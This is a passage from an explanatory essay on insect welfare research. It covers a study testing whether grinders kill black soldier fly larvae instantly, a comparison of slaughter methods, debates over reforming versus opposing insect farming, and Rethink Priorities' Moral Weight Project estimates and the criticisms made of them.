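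Advice for fly larvae may not suit beetle larvae, so Barrett and Fischer covered yellow mealworms separately. Their 2023 review, written with R. K. Godfrey and Alexandra Schnell, offers recommendations for that species.

### The grinding experiment

Researchers can measure how long slaughter takes, which makes it easier to study than happiness. In *Grinding as a slaughter method for farmed black soldier fly (Hermetia illucens) larvae* (2024), Barrett, Miranda and colleagues, including Fischer, tested whether a standard meat grinder kills larvae within one second.

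They first had to decide when a larva is dead. They took larvae of four sizes, cut each one across a single body segment with a razor blade, and poked both halves a second later. If either half crawled, rolled or thrashed, they counted the larva as alive. Very few died at once. From these results, the team estimated how likely a cut in each segment was to kill a larva instantly.

They then ground larvae in batches of 500 grams. They varied the size of the larvae, with averages of roughly 106 and 174 milligrams, and the size of the holes in the plate at the end of the grinder. With six runs for each combination, they sorted through samples of the output, noted where the blade had cut any body that was still fairly whole, and used the razor results to estimate how many larvae had died instantly. The size of the larvae made no difference, but the holes made a large one:

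| Hole diameter | Larvae stuck at the blade | Instant death among larvae that passed through | Instant death overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.55 mm | About 15% | 99% | 84% |
| 5.5 mm | About 10% | 85% | 76% |
| 12 mm | About 9% | 59% | 54% |

The smallest holes work best, but they leave the most larvae stuck at the blade when the machine stops, and only about 3% of those die instantly. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend holes of 2.55 mm or smaller, followed by a filler such as vegetables or dead larvae to push the last live ones through. They say this should kill 99% of larvae instantly. Producers with other machines, or with larvae outside the tested range, should run their own tests, and the paper includes a protocol for these.

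The team found that 99% of the larvae that got through the plate died at once. They did not test the filler, but assume it would get the rest through too. This is probably fine, because if the blade traps a roughly fixed amount, around 75 grams here, a farm that grinds larvae by the ton would leave only a tiny share behind. With 200 billion larvae a year, a 1% failure rate would still mean 2 billion that did not die at once.

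I would worry more about what counts as instant.

The timing starts when larvae reach the blade, but they spend almost four seconds in the machine, and 6% of those left in the feed tube had visible injuries. Movement is also an imperfect sign of life. The authors point out that headless vertebrates can make controlled movements too, so they may have counted some dead larvae as living. The opposite error is also possible, since a motionless piece might briefly contain a working brain.

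### Other ways to kill an insect

Grinding suits only farms that want a paste or powder. Sánchez-Velázquez and Hernández-Álvarez (2026) compare it with other slaughter methods in *Towards Bioethical and Functional Standards in the Slaughter Methods of Edible Insects* and conclude that no method is clearly best for all species.

Freezing is among the most common ways to kill farmed insects. British insect farmers often choose it for moral reasons, because they think it resembles a cold night, but there is little evidence that it is painless. The American Veterinary Medical Association warns that an insect's nervous system may stay active for a long time as it cools. Boiling sounds worse but might be better, because such a small body heats through very quickly. Carbon dioxide immobilises insects before another method kills them, though it may feel like suffocation and some insects may recover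 from it. Slowly drying live insects in an oven is hard to defend, since Fischer says it takes minutes at least.

The review reports a later study by Zacarias and colleagues, who tested grinding mealworms with filler. The chance of instant death was about 96% with 2.55 mm holes and filler, compared with about 73% with larger holes and no filler. This supports the advice from the fly study, though the result is slightly below 99%.

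Kinder killing methods may sometimes recover their cost by preserving the product better. When researchers killed young black soldier flies by freezing, enzymes kept breaking down the fat, and after two months in storage over 90% of the fat was free fatty acids. Forty seconds in boiling water prevented this. With crickets, however, powder from those killed by heat went rancid faster than powder from frozen ones.

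### Reform or opposition

In the podcast interview, Fischer describes his approach as "preventative medicine" for a young industry. His example is chicken sheds, which nobody designed with a way to kill a whole flock at once, so farmers are left with terrible options when disease breaks out. Insect farms could avoid such mistakes if researchers work out what to ask for before companies build them. He finds insect producers more open than the American chicken industry and believes many of them care about sustainability and take welfare seriously, though he acknowledges that their apparent concern might be "humane washing".

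He also told Ambrook Research, an online farming magazine, that producers have little to fear from regulation, given how much the law already lets chicken and pig farmers do. Warburton, of the insect producer Entosystem, was more worried, partly because such rules could affect how other farmers treat insects.

Opponents think the industry should not grow at all. Reddy (2025) argues in *Shutting the Gate on Insect-Based Agriculture* that industrial insect farming threatens to worsen the problems its supporters say it will solve, including climate change and food shortages. Biteau, Bry-Chevalier and colleagues (2025) find flaws in the research behind the industry's claims in *Bugs in the system*. According to *Three Common Assumptions Undermine Insect Farming Research*, a summary by the research group Faunalytics, these flaws are outdated environmental studies, unrealistic hopes of using food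 waste, and cost models that don't reflect commercial farms. If these critics are right, insect farming has much smaller benefits to weigh against the possible suffering of a trillion animals.

Welfare research may also help the industry to expand. In the grinding paper, Barrett and colleagues write that the lack of guidance on humane slaughter puts the industry's "social licence to operate" at risk, and they provide some guidance. One coauthor, Jeffery Tomberlin, declares a relationship with EVO Conversion Systems, a black soldier fly business. This doesn't make the results wrong, but a campaigner who wants the farms to close could reasonably wish that nobody had done the study.

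How much this matters depends on what insects' lives are like. If their lives are bad on balance, a reform that cuts each insect's suffering by 10% but helps the industry grow by more than about 11% increases total suffering. Better grinding changes only the last few seconds of a larva's life, so it probably cuts suffering by much less than 10%, and less growth would cancel the benefit. But if farmed insects can have good lives, growth is not a harm in itself. Fischer suggests that this may be possible even on dense, productive farms, though he doubts that it ever will be for pigs. He calls this the most optimistic reading and doesn't claim to know that it is correct.

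The case for reform also depends on whether opposition could work. When the podcast's hosts asked about stopping the industry's expansion, as campaigners are trying to do with octopus farming, Fischer said that he didn't research this and couldn't judge the strategy. One host had heard that a certifier of fish farms had ruled out insect feed. Working with producers makes good sense if the farms will be built anyway, but Fischer hasn't shown that they will, and an industry struggling with its costs may be easier to stop than it looked a few years ago.

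### Live insects in zoos

In *Feeder Insects*, Fischer (2025) takes a similar approach to the insects that zoos feed alive to other animals. The Smithsonian's National Zoo uses 121,000 crickets and 150,000 mealworms a week. A bearded dragon may eat 20,000 to 30,000 crickets in its life. The American zoo association's guidelines on the humane treatment of feeder animals cover only land vertebrates.

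Fischer applies the "3Rs" from animal research: replace animals where possible, reduce the number used, and refine methods to limit distress. He stresses that this is a low bar, because the 3Rs don't require anyone to justify the goal itself. A zoo would have to justify how it treats the crickets it feeds to its lizards, but not its decision to keep lizards. Opponents of insect farming would presumably say his work with producers has the same limitation.

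Fischer's recommendations for zoos are mild. They should house feeder insects properly, which they have reason to do anyway to keep colonies healthy. They should give dead insects to any predator that accepts them without training. Where an animal needs live prey, keepers can offer a few insects at a time so that it catches them quickly. Fischer gives the predators some priority because they are more likely to be sentient, but he thinks the large number of insects may still justify precautions.

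### What entomologists think

Reforms like these depend on the people who handle insects. Fischer has spoken with hundreds of entomologists at conferences. In *Caring about Bugs Isn't Weird*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2025, he reports that most of them consider some concern for insect welfare reasonable. They still want to dissect insects and control pests, but most prefer to kill insects in a less unpleasant way when they can. These conversations weren't a survey, and he admits that entomologists who dislike the subject may not want to talk to a philosopher.

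Fischer told a reader that entomologists would not go to much trouble for insect welfare, though more of those under 40 will now accept some inconvenience. Most entomologists believe that freezing, the easiest way to kill an insect, is also the kindest, but invertebrate vets are less sure.

In the same post, Fischer regrets having made concern for insects sound like a wild gamble on huge numbers. He would give invertebrates at most about 10% of near-term funding for animal causes, or $25 million to $30 million, and doubts that the organisations working on them could spend that much well yet. Doing harm by accident is also easy when so little is known about what insects need. The Arthropoda Foundation, on whose board he sits, funds research on those needs. In 2025 it gave about $160,000 to seven studies, as Fischer reports in *To a first approximation, all farmed animals are bugs* (2025).

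## How much could an insect's welfare count beside a human's?

The $160,000 that the Arthropoda Foundation gave to insect research could have gone to helping hens or buying malaria nets. Anyone who wants to compare these options needs to know how much an insect's welfare counts relative to a hen's or a child's. Donors have mostly avoided the question or guessed. From May 2021 to February 2023, Fischer led Rethink Priorities' Moral Weight Project, an attempt to find a better answer.

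### How the project works

The project assumes hedonism, the theory that welfare consists only of good and bad experiences. It also assumes unitarianism, the view that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them. If both are true, an animal's importance depends on how intense its experiences can be and how long they last.

An animal's welfare range is the difference between the best and worst welfare it can have at a given time, expressed here as a fraction of the human range. An animal with a range of 0.5 can have pleasures and pains about half as intense as a person's. The human "best" is the average welfare of an average person in full health, so it leaves out rare ecstasies. An animal's capacity for welfare is its welfare range multiplied by its lifespan. If the animal with a range of 0.5 lives for 10 years, it has a sixteenth of the capacity of a person who lives for 80.

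Nobody can measure the intensity of a feeling directly, so the team started from theories of what feelings are for. An animal may use feelings to track what is good or bad for it, to compare very different options, or to learn. The team searched the literature on 11 farmed species for evidence of over 100 traits that might be connected with these functions. The traits included parental care, some ability with numbers, and reversal learning, in which an animal stops making a response that used to earn a reward and switches to another.

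Laura Duffy, in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, explains how the team turned these traits into numbers:

1. Reviewers judged whether each species has each trait. "Likely yes" meant a probability between 75% and 100%, and "likely no" meant one below 25%. Traits that nobody had studied got zero.
2. A program used these probabilities to simulate each animal's traits 10,000 times. Traits that the team was confident about counted five times as much as the others.
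3. Eight models compared the animal's total with a human's, on the assumption that humans have every trait. One model simply divided the totals, and another cubed them first, which greatly reduces low scores. A ninth model used only the number of neurons. All nine had equal weight.
4. Duffy made a small adjustment for the possibility that some animals have more moments of experience per second than people do.
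5. She multiplied the results by the probability that the animal is sentient.

Rethink Priorities published the results in January 2023. The last column comes from Duffy and is already included in the welfare ranges:

| Animal | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Median probability of sentience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chickens | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 | 90% |
| Bees | 0 | 0.071 | 0.461 | 42% |
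| Salmon | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 | 33% |
| Black soldier flies | 0 | 0.013 | 0.196 | 22% |
| Silkworms | 0 | 0.002 | 0.073 | 4% |

Fischer calls these numbers placeholders and discourages people from using them where that level of precision would matter. He is more willing to defend rough orders of magnitude. Assuming hedonism and that the animals are sentient, he is 65% confident that the farmed vertebrates' welfare ranges are within a factor of ten of humans', and 60% confident that all the invertebrates' are within a factor of 100 of those vertebrates'. His estimates therefore allow that an insect could have a thousandth of a person's welfare range, and they leave a 40% chance that at least one of the invertebrates falls outside the factor of 100.

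A 2021 collaboration helped change Fischer's mind about insects. He told 80,000 Hours that he used to be comfortable with a 1% chance that invertebrates are sentient, and now thinks the range should be something like 10% to 50%.

Rethink Priorities' *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* argues that pleasure and pain are a large part of welfare on most theories, so replacing hedonism with another theory would probably change the estimated gap between humans and animals by less than a factor of ten. A change close to tenfold would still matter to a donor choosing between two charities.

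### A billion larvae

Suppose that a reform spares each of a billion fly larvae 10% of the negative half of its welfare range for 20 days. The benefit can be expressed in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs, each equal to one lost year of healthy human life. With the median for black soldier flies, the calculation is:

1,000,000,000 × 10% × (20 ÷ 365) × 0.013 ≈ 71,000 DALY-equivalents

The 0.013 already includes the probability of sentience, so multiplying by that again would count it twice. For each larva, the benefit is equivalent to about 37 minutes of healthy human life. Other figures from the project give very different totals:

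| Figure used | Welfare range | DALY-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Black soldier fly, 5th percentile | 0 | 0 |
| Silkworm, median | 0.002 | 11,000 |
| Black soldier fly, median | 0.013 | 71,000 |
| Silkworm, mean | 0.018 | 99,000 |
| Black soldier fly, mean | 0.044 | 241,000 |
| Black soldier fly, 95th percentile | 0.196 | 1,070,000 |

When a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked which estimate to use for fly larvae or mealworms, Fischer answered that the silkworm one was probably fine. The median silkworm estimate suggests 11,000. Fischer prefers medians because a few extreme results can pull a mean upwards, though he doesn't feel strongly about it. But a donor who wants to maximise expected value should use the mean, since a mean is an expected value. For silkworms, using the mean instead of the median makes the reform look nine times better.

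The calculation also assumes that each welfare range is symmetrical, with as much room for good experiences as for bad. Rethink Priorities illustrates why this matters with hypothetical chickens whose welfare runs from −9 to 1 and humans whose welfare runs from 0 to 100. It says that sparing a chicken a quarter of its negative range for a year would then avert 0.225 DALYs, instead of 0.025 with symmetrical ranges. But a quarter of 9 is 2.25, which is 0.0225 of the human range of 100, so 0.225 looks like a misplaced decimal point, and the correct figure is close to 0.025. If the human range is symmetrical, the totals in the table would at most double, even if larvae could only suffer.

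Governments could use such figures too. People who are asked what they would pay to protect animals tend to ignore how many there are. In one survey, respondents offered similar amounts to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. In *Beyond ordinal scales*, Fischer therefore wants animal welfare scientists to help economists put a value on a unit of welfare and multiply it by the number of animals. For illustration, he values a DALY at $100,000. At that price, the reform for larvae would be worth anything from nothing to $107 billion, so a regulator couldn't do much with the estimate yet.

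Fischer doesn't think anyone has to accept whatever these sums imply. He says that if he saves people rather than beehives, it may be because small harms don't always add up to outweigh a large one, or because death is much worse for a person than for a bee, not because he thinks bees barely feel anything. The first reason would also be grounds for doubting that a billion small benefits to larvae amount to 71,000 years of healthy human life.

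### Bees above salmon

The median for bees is higher than the median for salmon, though the two ranges overlap a great deal. Rethink Priorities finds this ranking implausible but kept it because it saw no non-arbitrary way to adjust the scores and worried about bias towards vertebrates. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Fischer attributes the ranking to how little is known about fish. Researchers find bees charming and have studied them closely, while few people have cared about the mental lives of the fish they eat. The models treat an unstudied trait as absent, so animals that have been studied less get lower scores.

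The main reason may instead be the probability of sentience that the team started with for salmon. The team took its starting probabilities from estimates that three researchers made in 2019. Those estimates didn't cover salmon, so the team used the figures for crabs, as a reader of the original post noticed. The medians for probability of sentience and welfare range both ended up about 1.3 times as high for bees as for salmon. Dividing medians like this is rough, but it suggests that most of the bees' lead comes from using the crab figures for salmon.

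The researchers had not covered black soldier flies or silkworms either, so the team gave the flies the starting probability of sentience for fruit flies and the silkworms the one for earthworms. The flies' median welfare range is 6.5 times the silkworms', and their median probability of sentience is 5.6 times as high. So when someone uses the silkworm figure for fly larvae, most of the reduction comes from the team's decision to give silkworms, which are caterpillars, the starting probability for earthworms.

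Scoring unknown traits as absent also has the strange effect that silkworms' score would usually go up if someone tested them for a trait that nobody had studied in them and concluded that they probably lack it. A trait that reviewers judge "likely no" gets an average probability of 12.5%, while an unstudied trait gets zero.

Other simplifications probably favour insects. The reviewers recorded whether an animal has a trait, but not how much of it, so a bee with a little reversal learning could get the same credit as a person. Rethink Priorities concedes that its results could change significantly if reversal learning had ten levels and shrimp reached only the second. Fischer didn't want to correct for this by guesswork. He told 80,000 Hours that for every adjustment someone wants to make in one direction, there is probably another in the opposite direction, and that surveys of experts might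 help.

### Neuron counts

Counting neurons would avoid most of these judgements. A person has about 86 billion neurons and a bee about 900,000, so a bee would count for roughly a hundred-thousandth of a person. A late-stage black soldier fly larva has about 20,000 brain cells. Weighted this way, the reform for a billion larvae would be worth about one DALY, even if larvae were certainly sentient.

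Fischer doesn't think it's crazy to use neuron counts to estimate how much an animal's welfare matters. He compares it to economists using income as a proxy for human welfare, which is crude but at least comes with data. But he objects that neuron counts depend heavily on body size and, if they track anything, may track intelligence. People don't normally think someone's pain matters more because they are more intelligent. Brains can also perform the same function with many neurons or few. Fischer mentions Richard Dawkins's suggestion that simpler animals might need stronger pain to warn them of harm, because they learn less.

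These are good reasons not to rely on neuron counts alone, but they don't show that a brain with 20,000 cells can produce feelings anywhere near as intense as ours. *Weighing animal welfare* (Fischer, 2024) has a chapter on the subject. In its 2023 estimates, Rethink Priorities gave neuron counts a ninth of the weight as a kind of compromise with people who take them more seriously. Even at that weight, the neuron model lowers the 5th percentile for pigs from 0.20 to 0.005.

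### Larvae and adults

A figure for adult flies may be a poor guide to the larvae that farms kill. Fischer and Emily Sandall compared young and adult insects of five species: yellow mealworms, black soldier flies, honey bees, house crickets and silkworms. They found direct evidence on only 19 of nearly 150 traits that might matter.

A black soldier fly's brain grows from about 20,000 cells in the last larval stage to about 330,000 in the adult. Most of the added cells are in the optic lobes, which process what the eyes see and hold 87% of the adult's brain cells. Larvae crawl around in their food, while adults have to fly and find mates. The rest of the brain only roughly doubles, to about 42,000 cells.

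Young insects can also do more than their small brains suggest. Fruit fly larvae search for food and defend themselves against parasitic wasps, and some flies and moths remember as adults what they learned as larvae. Honey bee larvae may be different, since workers feed and protect them, so they have less need of such abilities.

Fischer and Sandall conclude that adult insects are probably somewhat more likely than larvae to be sentient and can probably have somewhat more welfare. But they see no plausible argument that an adult matters 1,000 times as much as a larva. They argue that even if an adult bee had 400 times as many relevant brain cells as a bee larva, it would not be 400 times as likely to be sentient. A tarantula hawk wasp has roughly 400 times as many brain cells as some tiny parasitic wasps, which have about 4,600, but as far as anyone knows their behaviour is comparable.

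Fischer and Sandall also gave each insect a point for every trait it has and subtracted one for every trait it lacks. On this score, the life stages differed by less than a factor of ten. This result adds little, because a score built from 19 traits could hardly have shown a 1,000-fold gap even if one existed, and Fischer and Sandall admit that the small differences are an artefact of the scoring. Their case against a 1,000-fold discount rests on the lack of a good reason for it, which is a fair argument, although nobody has ruled out such a discount either.

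### Nematodes and microbes

Vasco Grilo, who writes about cost-effectiveness on the Effective Altruism Forum, applied the method to much simpler creatures. He took the project's average estimate of 6.8% for the probability that a nematode, a tiny roundworm, is sentient. He then used two of the project's nine models and set the other seven to zero. This still gave nematodes a welfare range of about 0.003, slightly above the silkworm median. There are around 10²¹ nematodes, so together they would have about 400 million times as much welfare at stake as all living people. With a guess of 0.46% for the probability that bacteria are sentient, bacteria would have nearly 5 quadrillion times as much at stake as people.

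Grilo doesn't believe these figures and thinks they show that the method can't produce small enough numbers. One of the models adds up 37 equally important traits. If reviewers judge that an animal is "likely no" on one trait and has no chance of having the others, the 12.5% probability assigned to "likely no" still gives it a welfare range of about 0.003, however simple the animal is. Grilo prefers the geometric mean of the project's estimate and the animal's share of human neurons. For a black soldier fly this gives 0.00023, which would cut the benefit of the larval reform from 71,000 DALY-equivalents to about 1,300.

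Fischer replied that his team built the models for questions donors face, such as whether they can ignore insects entirely, and never meant them as a general formula. He would not extend them to creatures whose probability of sentience is extremely low, though he admits he has no precise cutoff and some judgement is unavoidable. Duffy added that Fischer had thought of *adult* insects as the edge cases. She said he included silkworms to see what the models would imply and did not really think the models should extend to juveniles.

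A principled boundary is hard to find here, though it is reasonable to refuse to use a model outside the range it was built for. Duffy's average probability of sentience is almost the same for silkworms (8.2%) and nematodes (6.8%). The medians differ about tenfold, at 3.9% and 0.4%, but the silkworm figure was originally an earthworm's. Fischer had also told a reader that the silkworm estimates were probably fine for larvae, which is hard to reconcile with Duffy's account.

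Fischer now stands by only the estimates in *Weighing Animal Welfare*. The basic method is the same as in the earlier work, and the book's website calls the results ["tentative, proof-of-concept"]. Grilo lists the book's estimates for pigs, chickens, carp, octopuses, shrimp and black soldier flies. The book leaves out bees and silkworms, which the earlier work included, and has no estimate for larvae. Its average for adult black soldier flies is 0.073, up from 0.044 in the earlier work.

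When Fischer announced the book for Rethink Priorities, he said he still stands by the claim that many farmed animals can probably feel pain not much less intense than ours. The evidence for this is much better for pigs and chickens than for any insect.

### Digital minds

Fischer and Jeff Sebo took up a harder comparison, between the welfare of biological and digital minds, in their 2024 paper *Intersubstrate Welfare Comparisons*. They describe the task as important, difficult and potentially tractable. Fischer had sounded less hopeful when a reader asked whether the Moral Weight Project could cover AI models such as GPT-4. He strongly agreed that people should ask how much welfare such a system could have, not only whether it is sentient, but he called the problem "basically intractable given hedonism at this juncture".

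Fischer's reason is that we have no grounds for thinking that any state of an AI system is the same type of state as a feeling in an animal. With insects, the project could at least assume that feelings evolved to serve similar functions in bees and in people, so that a bee's ability to learn or choose might indicate how intensely it feels. A program could have the same abilities without that shared history, so counting its traits wouldn't tell us how intense its feelings are, if it has any. Dividing one's confidence among several models could also work for AI, but using the list of traits could not. He thinks the comparison may be possible on other theories of welfare, with a different method.
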